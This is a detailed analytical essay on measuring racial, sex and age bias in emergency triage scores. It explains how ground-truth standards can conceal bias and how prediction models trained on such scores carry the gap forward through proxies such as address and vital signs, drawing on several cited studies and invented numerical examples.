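These ratios are weaker evidence than they look, because they measure errors among all patients rather than among those who needed critical treatment. Suppose that 60 of every 1,000 men and 40 of every 1,000 women need critical treatment, and that nurses miss 20 of those men and 16 of those women. Nurses then undertriage 2.0 percent of all men and 1.6 percent of all women, a ratio of 0.80, which is close to what Sax and colleagues found. But they miss 33 percent of the men who need critical treatment and 40 percent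 of the women who do, so the scores are biased against women despite women's lower rate of undertriage. Adjusting for vital signs and earlier illnesses makes the groups' needs more similar but can't guarantee that they are equal. The same problem affects the figure of 18.5 percent, which would be too high if Black patients with similar vital signs needed critical treatment more often.

The result for older patients has a further weakness, because most of their apparent advantage comes from leaving overtriaged visits out of the calculation. Physicians order tests for most older patients, so a score of 3 rarely counts as overtriage. Only 17 percent of visits by patients aged 80 and over were overtriaged, compared with 41 percent of visits by patients under 30, so the exclusion removes a much larger share of young patients' visits. Among all visits, the rates of undertriage were nearly the same,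 at 3.0 percent for the oldest group and 3.3 percent for the youngest. Without the overtriaged visits, they become 3.6 and 5.6 percent. The racial gap does not depend on the exclusion in the same way, since nurses undertriaged 4.0 percent of all visits by Black patients and 3.1 percent of all visits by White patients.

### How much work the physician did

Researchers can also check triage scores against the amount of work a physician puts into a visit. If nurses give one group less urgent scores but physicians do more for that group, the nurses probably underestimated its needs. Two studies led by the emergency physician Joshua Joseph made this comparison and got opposite results.

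*Association of Race and Ethnicity With Triage Emergency Severity Index Scores* (Joseph, Landry and colleagues, 2022) examined records of 204,064 patients at one academic hospital, probably the one that produced the Boston records. *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage* (Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) examined 249,829 visits to seven hospitals in another network in the same region. Both studies compared patients with the same five complaints and measured physicians' work in relative value units, a billing measure that rises with the effort and complexity of a visit. A CT scan or an intravenous painkiller increases it, and so does more thorough documentation.

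The table shows averages for Black patients, followed by those for White patients. A higher score is less urgent.

| Complaint | Score, one hospital | Work, one hospital | Score, seven hospitals | Work, seven hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | 2.82 / 2.71 | 3.34 / 3.75 | 2.92 / 2.88 | 4.51 / 3.98 |
| Chest pain | 2.49 / 2.33 | 3.35 / 3.56 | 2.62 / 2.55 | 4.32 / 3.55 |
| Breathlessness | 2.28 / 2.14 | 3.84 / 4.09 | *2.70 / 2.70* | 4.13 / 3.54 |
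| Nausea or vomiting | 2.77 / 2.69 | 3.53 / 3.73 | 2.97 / 2.90 | 3.91 / 3.60 |
| Falls | 2.75 / 2.47 | 3.16 / 3.83 | 3.11 / 2.91 | *4.60 / 4.53* |

Italics mark differences that were not statistically significant. Hispanic patients also got less urgent scores than White patients for all five complaints in both studies. Physicians at the single hospital did less work for Hispanic patients than for White patients on every complaint, but those at the seven hospitals did more for abdominal pain, chest pain and breathlessness.

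Treating these results as measures of need leads to incompatible conclusions. Black patients seem to have needed less care at the single hospital, so their less urgent scores look justified, but at the seven hospitals they seem to have needed more, so nurses appear to have undertriaged them.

Differences in which hospitals Black and White patients went to could explain much of the reversal. The network has two large academic hospitals and five community hospitals, and the researchers pooled them without adjusting for where each visit took place. Suppose that physicians' work averages 4.6 units for White patients and 4.4 for Black patients at the academic hospitals, and 3.2 and 3.0 at the community hospitals. If 80 percent of Black patients but only 30 percent of White patients go to the academic hospitals, the pooled averages are 4.12 for Black patients and 3.62 for White patients. The pooled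 average is higher for Black patients even though physicians do less for them at both kinds of hospital. These invented pooled averages are close to the real ones for breathlessness.

Joseph and colleagues suggest that language also plays a part. A rushed triage nurse may not use a professional interpreter and may miss important details, while a physician who can't get a clear history may order more tests to compensate. At the seven hospitals, patients with chest pain whose primary language was not English got slightly less urgent scores than other patients with chest pain (2.62 versus 2.59) but much more physician work (4.38 units versus 3.70).

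Language barriers could explain much of the result for Hispanic patients, but little of the result for Black patients. English was the primary language of 52 percent of Hispanic patients, 89 percent of Black patients and 97 percent of White patients. If a language barrier adds 0.68 units of work, as it seems to for chest pain, differences in language would account for about half of the extra work for Hispanic patients with chest pain. For Black patients, they would account for about 0.05 of the 0.77 extra units.

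Age makes the reversal harder to explain. White patients at the seven hospitals had a median age of 56, compared with 41 for Black patients. Older patients usually need more tests, so one would expect physicians to do more for the White patients. When the researchers looked only at patients under 65, the extra work for Black patients with chest pain grew from 0.77 to 0.90 units. Age does explain some of the gap in scores. For falls, the gap shrank from 0.20 of a level among all adults to 0.10 among those under 50.

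Joseph and colleagues conclude from the seven hospitals that the gap in triage scores may matter more than its size suggests, because patients with less urgent scores turned out to need more involved care. That may be right, but the single-hospital study gives a reason not to use physicians' work as a measure of need. The researchers there took the lower figures for Black patients as a sign that physicians were treating them unequally too. They also note that a more urgent score can create work, since nurses often order tests for such patients before a physician arrives. But the difference remained among patients at level 3, so those early tests can't fully explain it.

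### Scoring the visits again by the rules

Romero Milà and colleagues (2026) re-scored 1.4 million visits to four emergency departments by applying the ESI's rules to the records, without using the treatment patients later received, and compared the results with the nurses' scores. Applied this way, the rules give patients with otherwise identical records the same score, whatever their race. The comparison shows where nurses departed from the rules, and for which patients.

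The gaps were larger among patients classed as lower risk under the rules. At the eastern adult site, the odds ratio for Black against White patients was 0.71 in the lower-risk group and 0.79 in the higher-risk group. The researchers interpret this to mean that White patients more often get the benefit of the doubt. A worried nurse can choose an urgent score even when the recorded facts don't clearly call for one, and nurses seem to do this more readily for White patients.

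This changes which patients appear to be harmed. Suppose that the ratios refer to high-acuity scores, and that the rules classify 200 of every 1,000 patients in each group as higher-risk. Suppose nurses give a high-acuity score to 70 percent of higher-risk White patients and 25 percent of lower-risk ones. With odds ratios of 0.79 and 0.71, about 65 percent of higher-risk Black patients and 19 percent of lower-risk ones would get a high-acuity score.

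| Per 1,000 patients | High-acuity scores, White | High-acuity scores, Black | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk by the rules (200) | 140 | 130 | 10 |
| Lower risk by the rules (800) | 200 | 153 | 47 |

In this example, Black patients get 57 fewer high-acuity scores, but only 10 of those would have gone to patients the rules classified as higher risk. Most of the gap comes from White patients with unremarkable records going ahead of Black patients with similar records. Each Black patient in the queue then waits a little longer, and few are in obvious danger.

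That conclusion is only partly reassuring, because patients who are lower risk by the rules can still be seriously ill. Nurses have discretion because the rules miss some of these patients. The invented woman with pressure in her chest, for example, may be seen quickly only if a nurse gives her the benefit of the doubt. If Black patients get the benefit of the doubt less often, some of the 47 missing scores belong to people who needed them.

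The rules are also an incomplete standard because they can use only what someone recorded, and part of that comes from the nurse. If a nurse types "anxiety" for one patient and "chest pain" for another with the same symptoms, the rules will assign them different risks. A nurse can also see that a patient is gray and sweating, even if no one records it. If White patients in the lower-risk group more often looked ill, or were closer to the threshold, nurses would have had good reason to move more of them up. Re-scoring measures how consistently nurses applied the scale, which is related to, but different from, how well they judged need.

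### Children in a behavioral health crisis

Hoffmann and colleagues checked children's triage scores against a standard that combines early measurements, such as vital signs and pain, with later care, including emergency drugs and admission.

The raw rate of undertriage was almost the same for Hispanic children as for Black and White children. It differed more by language, at 10.4 percent for children whose families preferred Spanish and 8.3 percent for those whose families preferred English. Miscommunication is a plausible cause, since emergency staff often work without professional interpreters.

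After adjustment, however, the racial gaps were substantial too. The odds of undertriage rather than appropriate triage were 1.28 times as high for Black children as for White children, and 1.46 times as high for Hispanic children as for White children. They were 1.31 times as high for families who preferred Spanish as for English speakers. The adjustment covered the hospital, year, age, sex, language, time of arrival and several other variables. Differences between hospitals are the most likely reason that it changed the result so much. If Black and Hispanic children mostly went to hospitals where undertriage was rarer for everyone, the combined rates could look equal even though those children were undertriaged more often than White children at the same hospital. The nearly equal raw rates are therefore weak evidence that nurses treated the groups alike.

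As in the California study, Black patients also had higher adjusted odds of overtriage (1.17). Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that clinicians may see Black children as older or more aggressive than they are, and so score them as more urgent. The same perception could also inflate the count of undertriage. Their list of emergency drugs includes those used to restrain patients, and a child at level 3 who gets one at any point in the visit counts as undertriaged. If staff sedate a frightened Black child whom they would have calmed in another way had the child been White, the nurse's score is counted as too low because the nurse did not anticipate the sedation.

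Standards based on treatment produce very high error rates for children in general. MDedge's *How Common Is Pediatric Emergency Mistriage?* reports on a study of more than a million children's visits in northern California, which classified only 34.1 percent as correctly triaged, 58.5 percent as overtriaged and 7.4 percent as undertriaged. Some of these apparent errors probably come from the standard rather than the triage. If a nurse gives a feverish baby a 3 and the physician then examines the baby and decides that no tests are necessary, the nurse has not necessarily made a mistake.

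### When the standard shares the bias

The main objection to all standards based on treatment is that physicians and nurses decide who gets treated. If they underestimate how sick the same patients are as the triage nurse did, the nurse's mistaken scores will look correct.

Extending the earlier biased-scores example shows how completely this can hide the problem. As before, nurses give high-acuity scores to 80 percent of the patients who need urgent care in group W and 70 percent in group B. In both groups, physicians give critical treatment to 90 percent of the patients who need it and have a high-acuity score. Among those who need it but have a less urgent score, physicians recognize and treat 50 percent in group W and 30 percent in group B. Nobody else gets critical treatment.

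| | Group W | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Needed urgent care | 300 | 300 |
| Had a high-acuity score | 240 (80%) | 210 (70%) |
| Treated after a high-acuity score | 216 | 189 |
| Treated after a less urgent score | 30 | 27 |
| High-acuity share of those treated | 88% | 88% |

Nurses undertriaged 90 patients in group B and 60 in group W. A researcher who uses treatment as the standard will count only 27 in group B and 30 in group W, and will find that nurses recognized 88 percent of the critically ill patients in both groups. This comparison leaves out the undertriaged patients whom physicians also missed.

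There is some evidence that triage scores influence later treatment in this way. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, studied 5,929 patients at the same 21 California hospitals with one of three dangerous diagnoses. Among patients with a tear in the wall of the aorta, physicians took 46 minutes to order a chest scan for those the nurse had undertriaged and 37 minutes for the others. They took 48 minutes rather than 31 to order drugs to protect the artery. Among patients with bleeding around the brain, scan orders came only about two minutes later for those who were undertriaged than for the others, but drugs to lower blood pressure came 33 minutes later. Undertriage did not delay the key tests for major heart attacks, probably because these hospitals give a rapid ECG to anyone who might be having one, whatever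 the triage score.

Such delays can also change whether a visit counts as an error. Under the California definitions, a level 2 patient who goes on a ventilator 50 minutes after arriving has had a grade 1 treatment and counts as undertriaged. If the same patient waits 70 minutes, the treatment is grade 2 and the score counts as correct. Slower care for one group would therefore make its triage scores look more accurate. Hoffmann and colleagues use a similar one-hour limit for emergency drugs given to children at level 2.

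Whether clinicians really do less for Black patients depends on the test. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, paired visits by Black and White adults of the same age and sex, with the same chief complaint and triage score. They did this for the Boston records and for a teaching hospital in Michigan. These are the rates in Boston, and the differences in Michigan were similar:

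| Test | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% |
| Metabolic panel (salts, kidney function and blood sugar) | 63.2% | 61.7% |
| Blood culture (for serious infection) | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| Troponin (for heart damage) | 17.2% | 19.3% |

Before matching, the difference for blood counts was 9.1 percentage points, so most of it came from differences in age, complaint and the other matched variables. Results were similar when the researchers left the triage score out of the matching, so bias in the score is unlikely to explain them. The researchers can't tell whether the remaining differences reflect need. For example, physicians may have ordered more troponin tests for Black patients because they had more reason to suspect heart damage.

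Differences this small could still distort a standard based on resources. In the California study, the 4.6 percent higher relative risk of overtriage among Black patients corresponds to about 1.2 percentage points. A level 3 patient who doesn't receive one type of test can fall below the minimum of two resources and be counted as overtriaged, so a difference in testing of one or two percentage points could produce the entire result. The higher rate of overtriage is therefore poor evidence that nurses rate Black patients as more urgent than they are.

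The evidence on undertriage is stronger, because giving Black patients fewer treatments would tend to make undertriage look rarer than it is. If physicians underestimated how sick Black patients were, as nurses did, the true excess would be larger than 18.5 percent. Some care could have the opposite effect, such as sedatives, which staff may give to Black patients too readily, and extra tests that make up for an incomplete history. Repeating the analysis without psychotropic drugs would show how much those drugs affect the result. Sax and colleagues' finding supports the view that triage scores are biased against Black patients, but it doesn't reliably measure how large the bias is.

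### Standards that depend less on clinicians

Four other standards that researchers have used or could use depend less on clinicians' choices, though all have other weaknesses. Death depends least on those choices, followed by laboratory values, return visits and blinded expert review.

Death is an outcome that does not depend on a clinician's opinion. Zhang, Carabello and colleagues (2020), in *Trends of Racial/Ethnic Differences in Emergency Department Care Outcomes Among Adults*, studied outcomes in a national survey of US emergency visits from 2005 to 2016. Murtha's news article *Race plays a role in ED outcomes* (2023) reports that Black patients were 10 percent less likely than White patients to be admitted but 1.26 times as likely to die in the emergency department or hospital. One would expect this combination if staff were underestimating how ill Black patients were. It could also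 arise if Black patients more often arrived with incurable illnesses or went to hospitals with worse results for everyone.

Death is a poor guide to individual scores because it depends on care as well as need. A patient who survives a heart attack because the nurse spotted it at once counts as not having needed urgent care, while a dying cancer patient whose family has chosen comfort over treatment counts as having needed it. A single hospital may also have too few deaths to compare by race and complaint, and its records miss people who die at home after discharge unless researchers link them to a death register. Adding admission to intensive care, as Nguyen did in the study of older patients, provides more cases but makes the measure depend on a clinician's decision again.

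**Laboratory values.** A machine measures the potassium in a blood sample without using the patient's race. Clinicians influence only whether a patient is tested, but that influence is large, since more than a third of the matched patients in Boston had no blood count. Chang and colleagues point out that developers often treat untested patients as if their results were normal. If a nurse gives a triage score of 3 to a patient with a serious infection and nobody takes a blood culture, the score will then seem correct.

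Researchers could reduce this problem by using a test that nearly everyone with a given complaint has, such as troponin in a hospital that measures it for all adults with chest pain. They could then compare how often Black and White patients with clearly raised levels had received a high-acuity score. This is close to the comparison in the definition of label bias. But the method works only for conditions that a blood test can detect, and the usual blood tests are normal in many emergencies, at least at first.

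A patient who is sent home and returns seriously ill within days may have needed more care the first time. *Testing for the Role of Prejudice in Emergency Departments Using Bounceback Rates* (Anwar and Fang, 2011) cites estimates that about 3 percent of US emergency patients return within 72 hours, and that between 18 and 30 percent of those returns follow a possible medical error. Return visits test the decision to send someone home, not the triage score, but they show how hard it is to infer bias from outcomes.

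Comparing return rates alone would be misleading. Suppose physicians send home everyone whose risk of a serious problem is below 5 percent. If many White patients come with trivial complaints, the average risk among those sent home might be 2 percent for White patients and 3 percent for Black patients. A larger share of Black patients would then return, even though physicians had applied the same rule to everyone. Economists call this the infra-marginality problem. The averages include patients who were nowhere near the threshold, while bias shows in how physicians treat those close to it.

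Anwar and Fang looked only at patients whom physicians tested before sending home. In their model, physicians discharge obviously well patients without tests and admit obviously ill ones. They test the patients in between, choosing tests just accurate enough that a negative result lowers the risk to the highest level they will accept when sending a patient home. The tested patients who go home then all have the same remaining risk, so their return rate reveals that threshold. A higher return rate for Black or Hispanic patients would mean that physicians were willing to take bigger risks with them. Anwar and Fang found no evidence of this in 2006 and 2007 records from California and New Jersey.

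The result is reassuring only if the model is right. Anwar and Fang acknowledge that the model relies on a strong assumption, that physicians can choose tests of any accuracy. It also assumes that everyone who gets seriously ill comes back. A patient who felt ignored the first time may go elsewhere or stay at home, and in the New Jersey records the researchers could follow patients only within one hospital. If Black patients were less likely to return to the same hospital, the analysis would miss some of the discharges that went wrong. The outcome was also very rare, 0.05 percent in New Jersey and 0.10 percent in California, because the researchers counted only returns that looked like the result of a mistake.

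**Blinded expert review.** Experienced clinicians can read the record of a visit and decide what score the patient should have had, allowing for pain, confusion and unusual circumstances that a formula ignores. In Sax and colleagues' study of the three dangerous diagnoses, two of the researchers reviewed 50 visits without seeing how the formula had classified them. Their judgments matched the formula's on more than 95 percent of the visits it classified as undertriaged or correctly triaged, but on fewer than half of those it classified as overtriaged. Many of the patients classified as overtriaged had heart attacks that ambulance crews had already diagnosed. Nurses had rightly given them a 1, and they had passed through the department too quickly to have any treatment there. The sample must have contained few visits classified as overtriaged, since the formula put only 2 percent of patients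 in that category, but the cause of the error was clear enough that the researchers dropped the category.

Expert review is the least independent check because the experts rely on what staff wrote and which tests staff ordered. If a nurse recorded a Black patient's pain as milder than it was, or nobody ordered the scan that would have found a clot, the reviewers will probably agree that the patient could wait. Hiding the formula's answer from reviewers does not solve this problem, and a study of racial bias would also have to hide the patient's race, including clues to it in the notes. Even then, reviewers who know how the visit ended may think the danger was obvious from the start. It would be fairest to show them only what the triage nurse could have known and ask for a score, then show them the rest of the record and ask again. The first score would help identify errors the nurse could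 have avoided, and the second would be closer to the patient's need.

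## How a model learns the gap, with and without race as an input

There is fairly good evidence that triage scores are biased against Black patients, although nobody has measured the bias precisely. Whether a model trained on the scores repeats that bias depends largely on its inputs. A race-blind model, which does not receive race as an input, may repeat nearly all of the bias, some of it, or none.

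### The prediction with the smallest error

Developers train a model by adjusting it until its predictions are as close as possible to the recorded labels. Take all past patients with identical inputs, and suppose that nurses gave a share *q* of them a high-acuity score. The model must make a single prediction, *c*, for all of these patients. If a high-acuity score counts as 1 and any other score as 0, the average squared error is

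*q*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *q*)*c*² = (*c* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term doesn't depend on *c*, so the error is smallest when *c* = *q*. The best prediction is therefore the rate at which nurses gave these patients a high-acuity score, regardless of what the patients needed. Logarithmic loss, another common measure of error, is also smallest when *c* = *q*. Real patients rarely have identical inputs, so a model estimates *q* from similar patients and gets close to it only with enough data.

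If race is an input, the model can learn a separate rate for each group. If it isn't, and no other input differs, patients from both groups get the same prediction, which is a blend of the two rates:

P(S = 1 | x) = *w* × P(S = 1 | x, G = W) + (1 − *w*) × P(S = 1 | x, G = B)

Here x stands for the inputs, and *w* is the share of patients with those inputs who belong to group W.

In the earlier example of biased scores, groups W and B are equally large and equally ill, but nurses give a high-acuity score to 80 percent of urgent patients in W and 70 percent in B. Suppose the model's inputs indicate how likely a patient is to need urgent care but contain no information about the patient's group.

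| Patient's chance of needing urgent care | With race: group W | With race: group B | Without race: both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Even | 47.5% | 40% | 43.75% |
| None | 15% | 10% | 12.5% |

Without race as an input, the difference between the groups disappears. The label is still wrong because nurses missed a quarter of all urgent patients, and the model has learned that rate for everyone. Urgent patients in group B gain five percentage points compared with the model that uses race, and those in group W lose five.

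The blend is closer to the larger group's rate. In the Boston records, White patients made about 72 percent of the visits by Black and White patients. Even if nurses at two hospitals were equally biased, the race-blind prediction for urgent patients would be about 77 percent at the hospital where group W had that share and about 73 percent at the one where group B did.

A tool that suggests scores also needs a cutoff. If it suggests a high-acuity score whenever the prediction is at least 50 percent, every patient who certainly needs urgent care gets one, because the predictions for these patients are 70, 75 or 80 percent. The bias then affects only uncertain cases. With race as an input, the tool suggests a high-acuity score for a patient in group W once the chance of needing urgent care reaches 54 percent, but for a patient in group B only once it reaches 67 percent. Without race, the threshold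 is 60 percent for everyone.

Leaving out race does not remove a gap that reflects need, as long as the other inputs contain information about that need. In the lower-need example, nurses score both groups by the same standard, but fewer patients in group B are urgent. A race-blind model that can identify urgent patients gives average predictions of 28.0 percent for group B and 34.5 percent for group W, which are correct. If the inputs contained no information about need, the model would predict 31.25 percent for everyone and miss a real difference between the groups.

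### How a proxy brings the gap back

The blend gives both groups the same prediction only if the inputs contain no proxy for group. Suppose that 80 percent of patients in group B and 20 percent in group W live in one part of town, and that address is unrelated to need. Among urgent patients from that area, four in five belong to group B, so the recorded high-acuity rate is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 80 = 72 percent. Elsewhere it is 78 percent. A model given the address learns both rates. Its average prediction for urgent patients is then 73.2 percent in group B and 76.8 percent in group W, which reproduces 3.6 points of the original 10-point gap.

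| Share of group B with the trait | Share of group W with the trait | Average prediction, B | Average prediction, W | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0 |
| 60% | 40% | 74.8% | 75.2% | 0.4 |
| 67% | 33% | 74.4% | 75.6% | 1.1 |
| 80% | 20% | 73.2% | 76.8% | 3.6 |
| 90% | 10% | 71.8% | 78.2% | 6.4 |
| 100% | 0% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 10.0 |

A single weak proxy restores little of the gap, but several together restore more. Three unrelated traits that each identify the group correctly two times out of three would together restore 2.8 points.

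Ceccon and colleagues found a similar pattern when they changed some training labels and tested the models on unchanged labels. In chest x-rays, a model could tell women from men almost perfectly (AUC 0.998). After the researchers relabelled 20 percent of the women's positive cases as negative, the gap between men and women in the share of positive cases the model found grew from 1 to 9 percentage points, while results for men stayed fairly stable. In an employment dataset, where race was harder to infer (AUC 0.68), the same amount of relabelling left the racial gap at 5 points. Relabelling every positive case in the disadvantaged group raised the gap only to 9 points, partly because the model also found fewer positives in the other group, as one would expect from a blend.

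Collecting more records from a disadvantaged group may not help if the new records contain the same bias. With 20 percent of the positives relabelled, Ceccon and colleagues got a smaller gap in six of eight comparisons by leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data. Most of these differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

Even without a proxy for race, bias can also enter a race-blind model through an input that staff have already biased, such as the triage score in the earlier admission model example.

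Label bias carries over to a race-blind model to the extent that its inputs identify a patient's group or contain biased judgements. If they do neither, the model's predictions for both groups reflect the same blend of the standards applied to each group in the training labels.

### Two admission models trained on the Boston records

*Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (Licoppe, An and colleagues, 2026) compared neural networks with and without race as an input. The researchers used 376,211 visits from the Boston records, 70 percent for training and 30 percent for testing. Both models received the patient's age, sex, time and mode of arrival, vital signs, triage score and the words of the chief complaint, and one also received race. The researchers trained each model 50 times and averaged the predictions. In each run, both models started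 from the same parameter values and received the records in the same order, so that chance differences in training would not look like an effect of race.

Adding race as an input made almost no difference to overall performance. The AUC was 0.838 without it and 0.839 with it, and both models predicted 76.8 percent of visits correctly. But adding race changed the average predicted chance of admission for each group. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

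| Records used | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | +1.9 | −3.1 | −5.0 | −1.2 | −1.0 |
| Groups made equally large | +3.2 | −1.5 | −3.0 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Equally large, race shuffled | +0.2 | +0.3 | 0.0 | −0.3 | +0.8 |

The first row fits the mechanism described above. A model without race blends the groups' admission rates, and adding race lets the predictions for each group move towards that group's own rate. The changes should roughly cancel across all patients, because both models are fitted to the same total number of admissions. Weighted by group size, the changes add up to only −0.1 points.

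For the second row, the researchers duplicated randomly chosen visits by patients who were not White until every group was as large as the White group, then retrained both models. White patients' share of the data fell from 59 to 20 percent, so the blend moved away from their admission rate and towards the other groups' rates. Adding race then raised White patients' predictions more than it had before the duplication, and lowered most other groups' predictions less.

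The differences between groups were nearly the same in the original and balanced records. Adding race lowered Black patients' predictions relative to White patients' by 5.0 points in the original records and by 4.7 in the balanced ones. For Asian patients, the figures were 3.1 and 2.7. Licoppe and colleagues conclude that race had no meaningful effect for Asian patients, but the shift of +0.5 in the balanced records means only that these patients' admission rate was close to the average of the five groups. The abstract can mislead in the same way, because it gives the shifts from the balanced records, such as −1.5 for Black patients, next to effect sizes from the original records.

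For the third row, the researchers assigned patients random races when making predictions in the balanced data. The shifts almost disappeared, so they came from the race entry, not from noise in training. This check can't show why race was related to admission in the records.

Small average shifts had larger effects on patients near the cutoff. Adding race as an input lowered the share of admissions the model correctly predicted from 53.5 to 43.2 percent for Black patients and from 48.9 to 38.9 percent for Hispanic patients. For White patients, the share rose slightly, from 64.7 to 65.4 percent. Among Black patients in the test data, the model with race missed about 735 more admissions but raised about 775 fewer false alarms, so its overall accuracy didn't fall.

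These shifts don't prove that the admission records are biased. In the earlier example where one record has two explanations, a model given only the patient's group predicts 34.5 percent for group W and 28.0 percent for group B, while a model with no inputs predicts 31.25 percent for both. Adding group shifts the predictions by +3.25 and −3.25 points whether the cause is label bias or lower need. In the Boston data, White patients with the same complaint and vital signs may have had more serious medical histories, which neither model received. Equally, Black patients may have been just as ill but less likely to be admitted. Licoppe and colleagues warn against a causal interpretation.

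A small shift wouldn't prove that the records were fair either. Adding race changes urgent patients' predictions by 5 points when there is no proxy, but by only 3.2 points in the example where address correctly indicates group four times out of five. Better proxies make the change smaller because the race-blind model has already learned more of the gap from them.

### Unequal weight on the triage score

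Coggan and colleagues also trained an admission model on their records from the children's hospital in Boston. They trained it on the first three and a half years of visits and tested it on about a year of later visits. The model updated its prediction every hour as new information arrived. Its AUC was 0.921 at the start of the visit, 0.928 after one hour and 0.970 at the end. By the end, its inputs also included the tests ordered and the drugs given. The staff who order these also decide whether to admit the child, so a high AUC at that stage partly reflects decisions they have already made.

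The researchers then used SHAP, which splits each prediction into the amount each input added or subtracted. The triage score was one of the most influential inputs. A less urgent score lowered the predictions more for Black and Hispanic children than for White children, while an urgent score raised them more for White children. Coggan and colleagues conclude that "models trained on biased data will apply those biases to future cohorts."

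The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. Race was an input, so the model could learn to interpret the same triage score differently for each group. At a score of 2, Black children had lower odds of admission than similar White children, and an accurate model of the records would reproduce that difference. As with the Boston adults, the difference could come from biased physicians or from illness that the inputs don't capture. The researchers did not train a second model without race, so the results don't show whether leaving it out would have changed the model's predictions.

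Average SHAP values can also differ between groups even when the model responds to each score the same way in every group. Suppose that a score of 2 adds 15 points to every child's prediction and a score of 4 subtracts 15. If 30 percent of White children score 2 and 20 percent score 4, their average contribution is +1.5 points. If those shares are reversed for Black children, theirs is −1.5. The sample was also small, with SHAP values from 1,000 random moments during visits. Only about 150 of these would belong to Black children if the sample matched their share of visits.

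A proper test would compare models with and without race as an input, using children who were equally ill by a measure independent of staff decisions. If the predictions still differed by race, the model would have passed on a bias. Without such a measure, the SHAP results show only that the model learned different patterns for different groups.

### Inferring race from vital signs

A triage model that doesn't take race as an input still has many possible proxies for it. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) lists insurance, earlier emergency visits, access to primary care and unstable housing as variables that help predict a patient's care but can also reflect inequality. The children's hospital model relied heavily on how far families had travelled, which may indicate both where they live and how complicated the child's illness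 is.

Even vital signs contain some information about race. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, tested this with intensive care records from across the United States. They matched 844 Black patients with 844 White patients on age, gender, diagnosis and severity of illness, then trained models to infer race from heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. The best model reached an AUC of 0.74, and the same method reached 0.67 for Hispanic and White patients.

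Much of the information came from the pulse oximeter, the device clipped to a finger to measure blood oxygen. Using its readings together with heart and breathing rates gave an AUC of 0.72. Replacing the oximeter readings with measurements from inside an artery lowered the AUC to 0.60. This fits the evidence that skin color affects oximeter readings. The device can therefore give some patients a misleading reading and also help a model infer their race.

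These results probably overstate what a triage model could infer from vital signs. The researchers used the minimum, maximum and variance of each patient's readings over 24 hours, whereas a triage nurse usually takes one set. Their patients were also in intensive care with a line in an artery, unlike most people who walk into an emergency department. Velichkovska and colleagues say that their model correctly identified about two patients in three. In the example above, a proxy of that strength restores about 1 of the 10 points. Vital signs alone would therefore restore little of a gap, but they could add to what a model infers from insurance, address and earlier visits. Developers can't simply remove vital signs, because they are also among the best evidence of need.

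### Conditions missing from the record

A model can also underestimate one group's risk when the labels are correct, if the inputs are less complete for that group. Suppose 100 patients in each group arrive with a serious infection, and staff order a blood test for 80 in group W and 60 in group B. If developers fill in the missing results as normal, the data will show false normal results for 20 of these patients in group W and 40 in group B. A model that relies on the test will underestimate the risk for twice as many patients in group B as in group W, whether or not race is an input.

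In a review of 107 risk models based on health records, 49 did not account for missing data, according to *Potential source of bias in AI models*, a study of lactate tests in patients with sepsis. Chang and colleagues found that testing rates for Black and White patients in emergency departments differed by only one or two percentage points for most tests, much less than in this example.

In *Exploring the impact of missingness on racial disparities in predictive performance*, Teeple, Smith and colleagues (2023) studied missing medical histories using a version of TriageGO, a race-blind tool in use at several US emergency departments. TriageGO estimates a patient's risk of admission, an emergency procedure, and death or intensive care, then converts these risks into a recommended triage level. One of its inputs is the problem list, where clinicians record a patient's illnesses. A blank list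 can mean that the patient is healthy or that nobody has recorded their conditions.

The researchers trained the model on 61,782 visits by Black and White patients to Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, keeping 30 percent for testing. They tested it first with the problem lists available at triage and then with the fuller lists available when the patient left. The fuller lists improved the predictions for both groups. For admission, the AUC rose from 0.773 to 0.830 among Black patients and from 0.741 to 0.799 among White patients. The share of admissions that the model missed fell by 14 percentage points for Black patients and 16 for White patients. Neither improvement differed significantly between the groups.

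The result suggests that missing histories did not cause a large racial difference in this model's accuracy, but the experiment could fill in only what staff eventually wrote down. About 36 percent of visits in both groups began with a blank list. By the end of the visit, it was still blank for 24.1 percent of Black patients' visits and 20.4 percent of White patients'. Black patients were also more likely to leave without seeing a clinician (15.1 against 12.6 percent), and staff had no chance to update the lists of those who left. If more of the Black patients' illnesses stayed unrecorded, the experiment would underestimate the harm to them.

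The fuller lists also contained information that no triage tool could have had. Some conditions developed during the stay, and admitted patients had more time to receive a diagnosis. Teeple and colleagues got similar results when they left out later entries for sepsis and sudden kidney damage, the two most obvious examples. Other diagnoses could still have revealed who had been admitted.

### Changing the patient's sex in the notes

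Another way to check what a model has learned is to change one fact about a patient and see whether the prediction changes. Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, using a language model they had trained to predict nurses' triage scores. Unlike a general-purpose language model's answers, this model's answers come largely from one hospital's past scores.

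The researchers used 144,888 visits to a hospital in Bordeaux, France, half for training and half for testing. A second language model rewrote each test record to change the patient's sex, leaving the medical facts alone. The researchers excluded conditions that only one sex can have, such as pregnancy. Two reviewers checked 500 of the rewritten records and found no serious changes to the medical content. The trained model then scored both versions of each record.

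The predicted score changed in 8.4 percent of pairs. The changes went in both directions, but on balance the female version was 1.1 percentage points more likely than the male version to get a less urgent score. On the Boston records, the difference was 2.2 points. This matches the direction of the recorded gap in Boston, where Coggan and colleagues found that men were more likely than women to get a high-acuity score. The average difference was only 0.01 of a triage level in Bordeaux and 0.02 in Boston.

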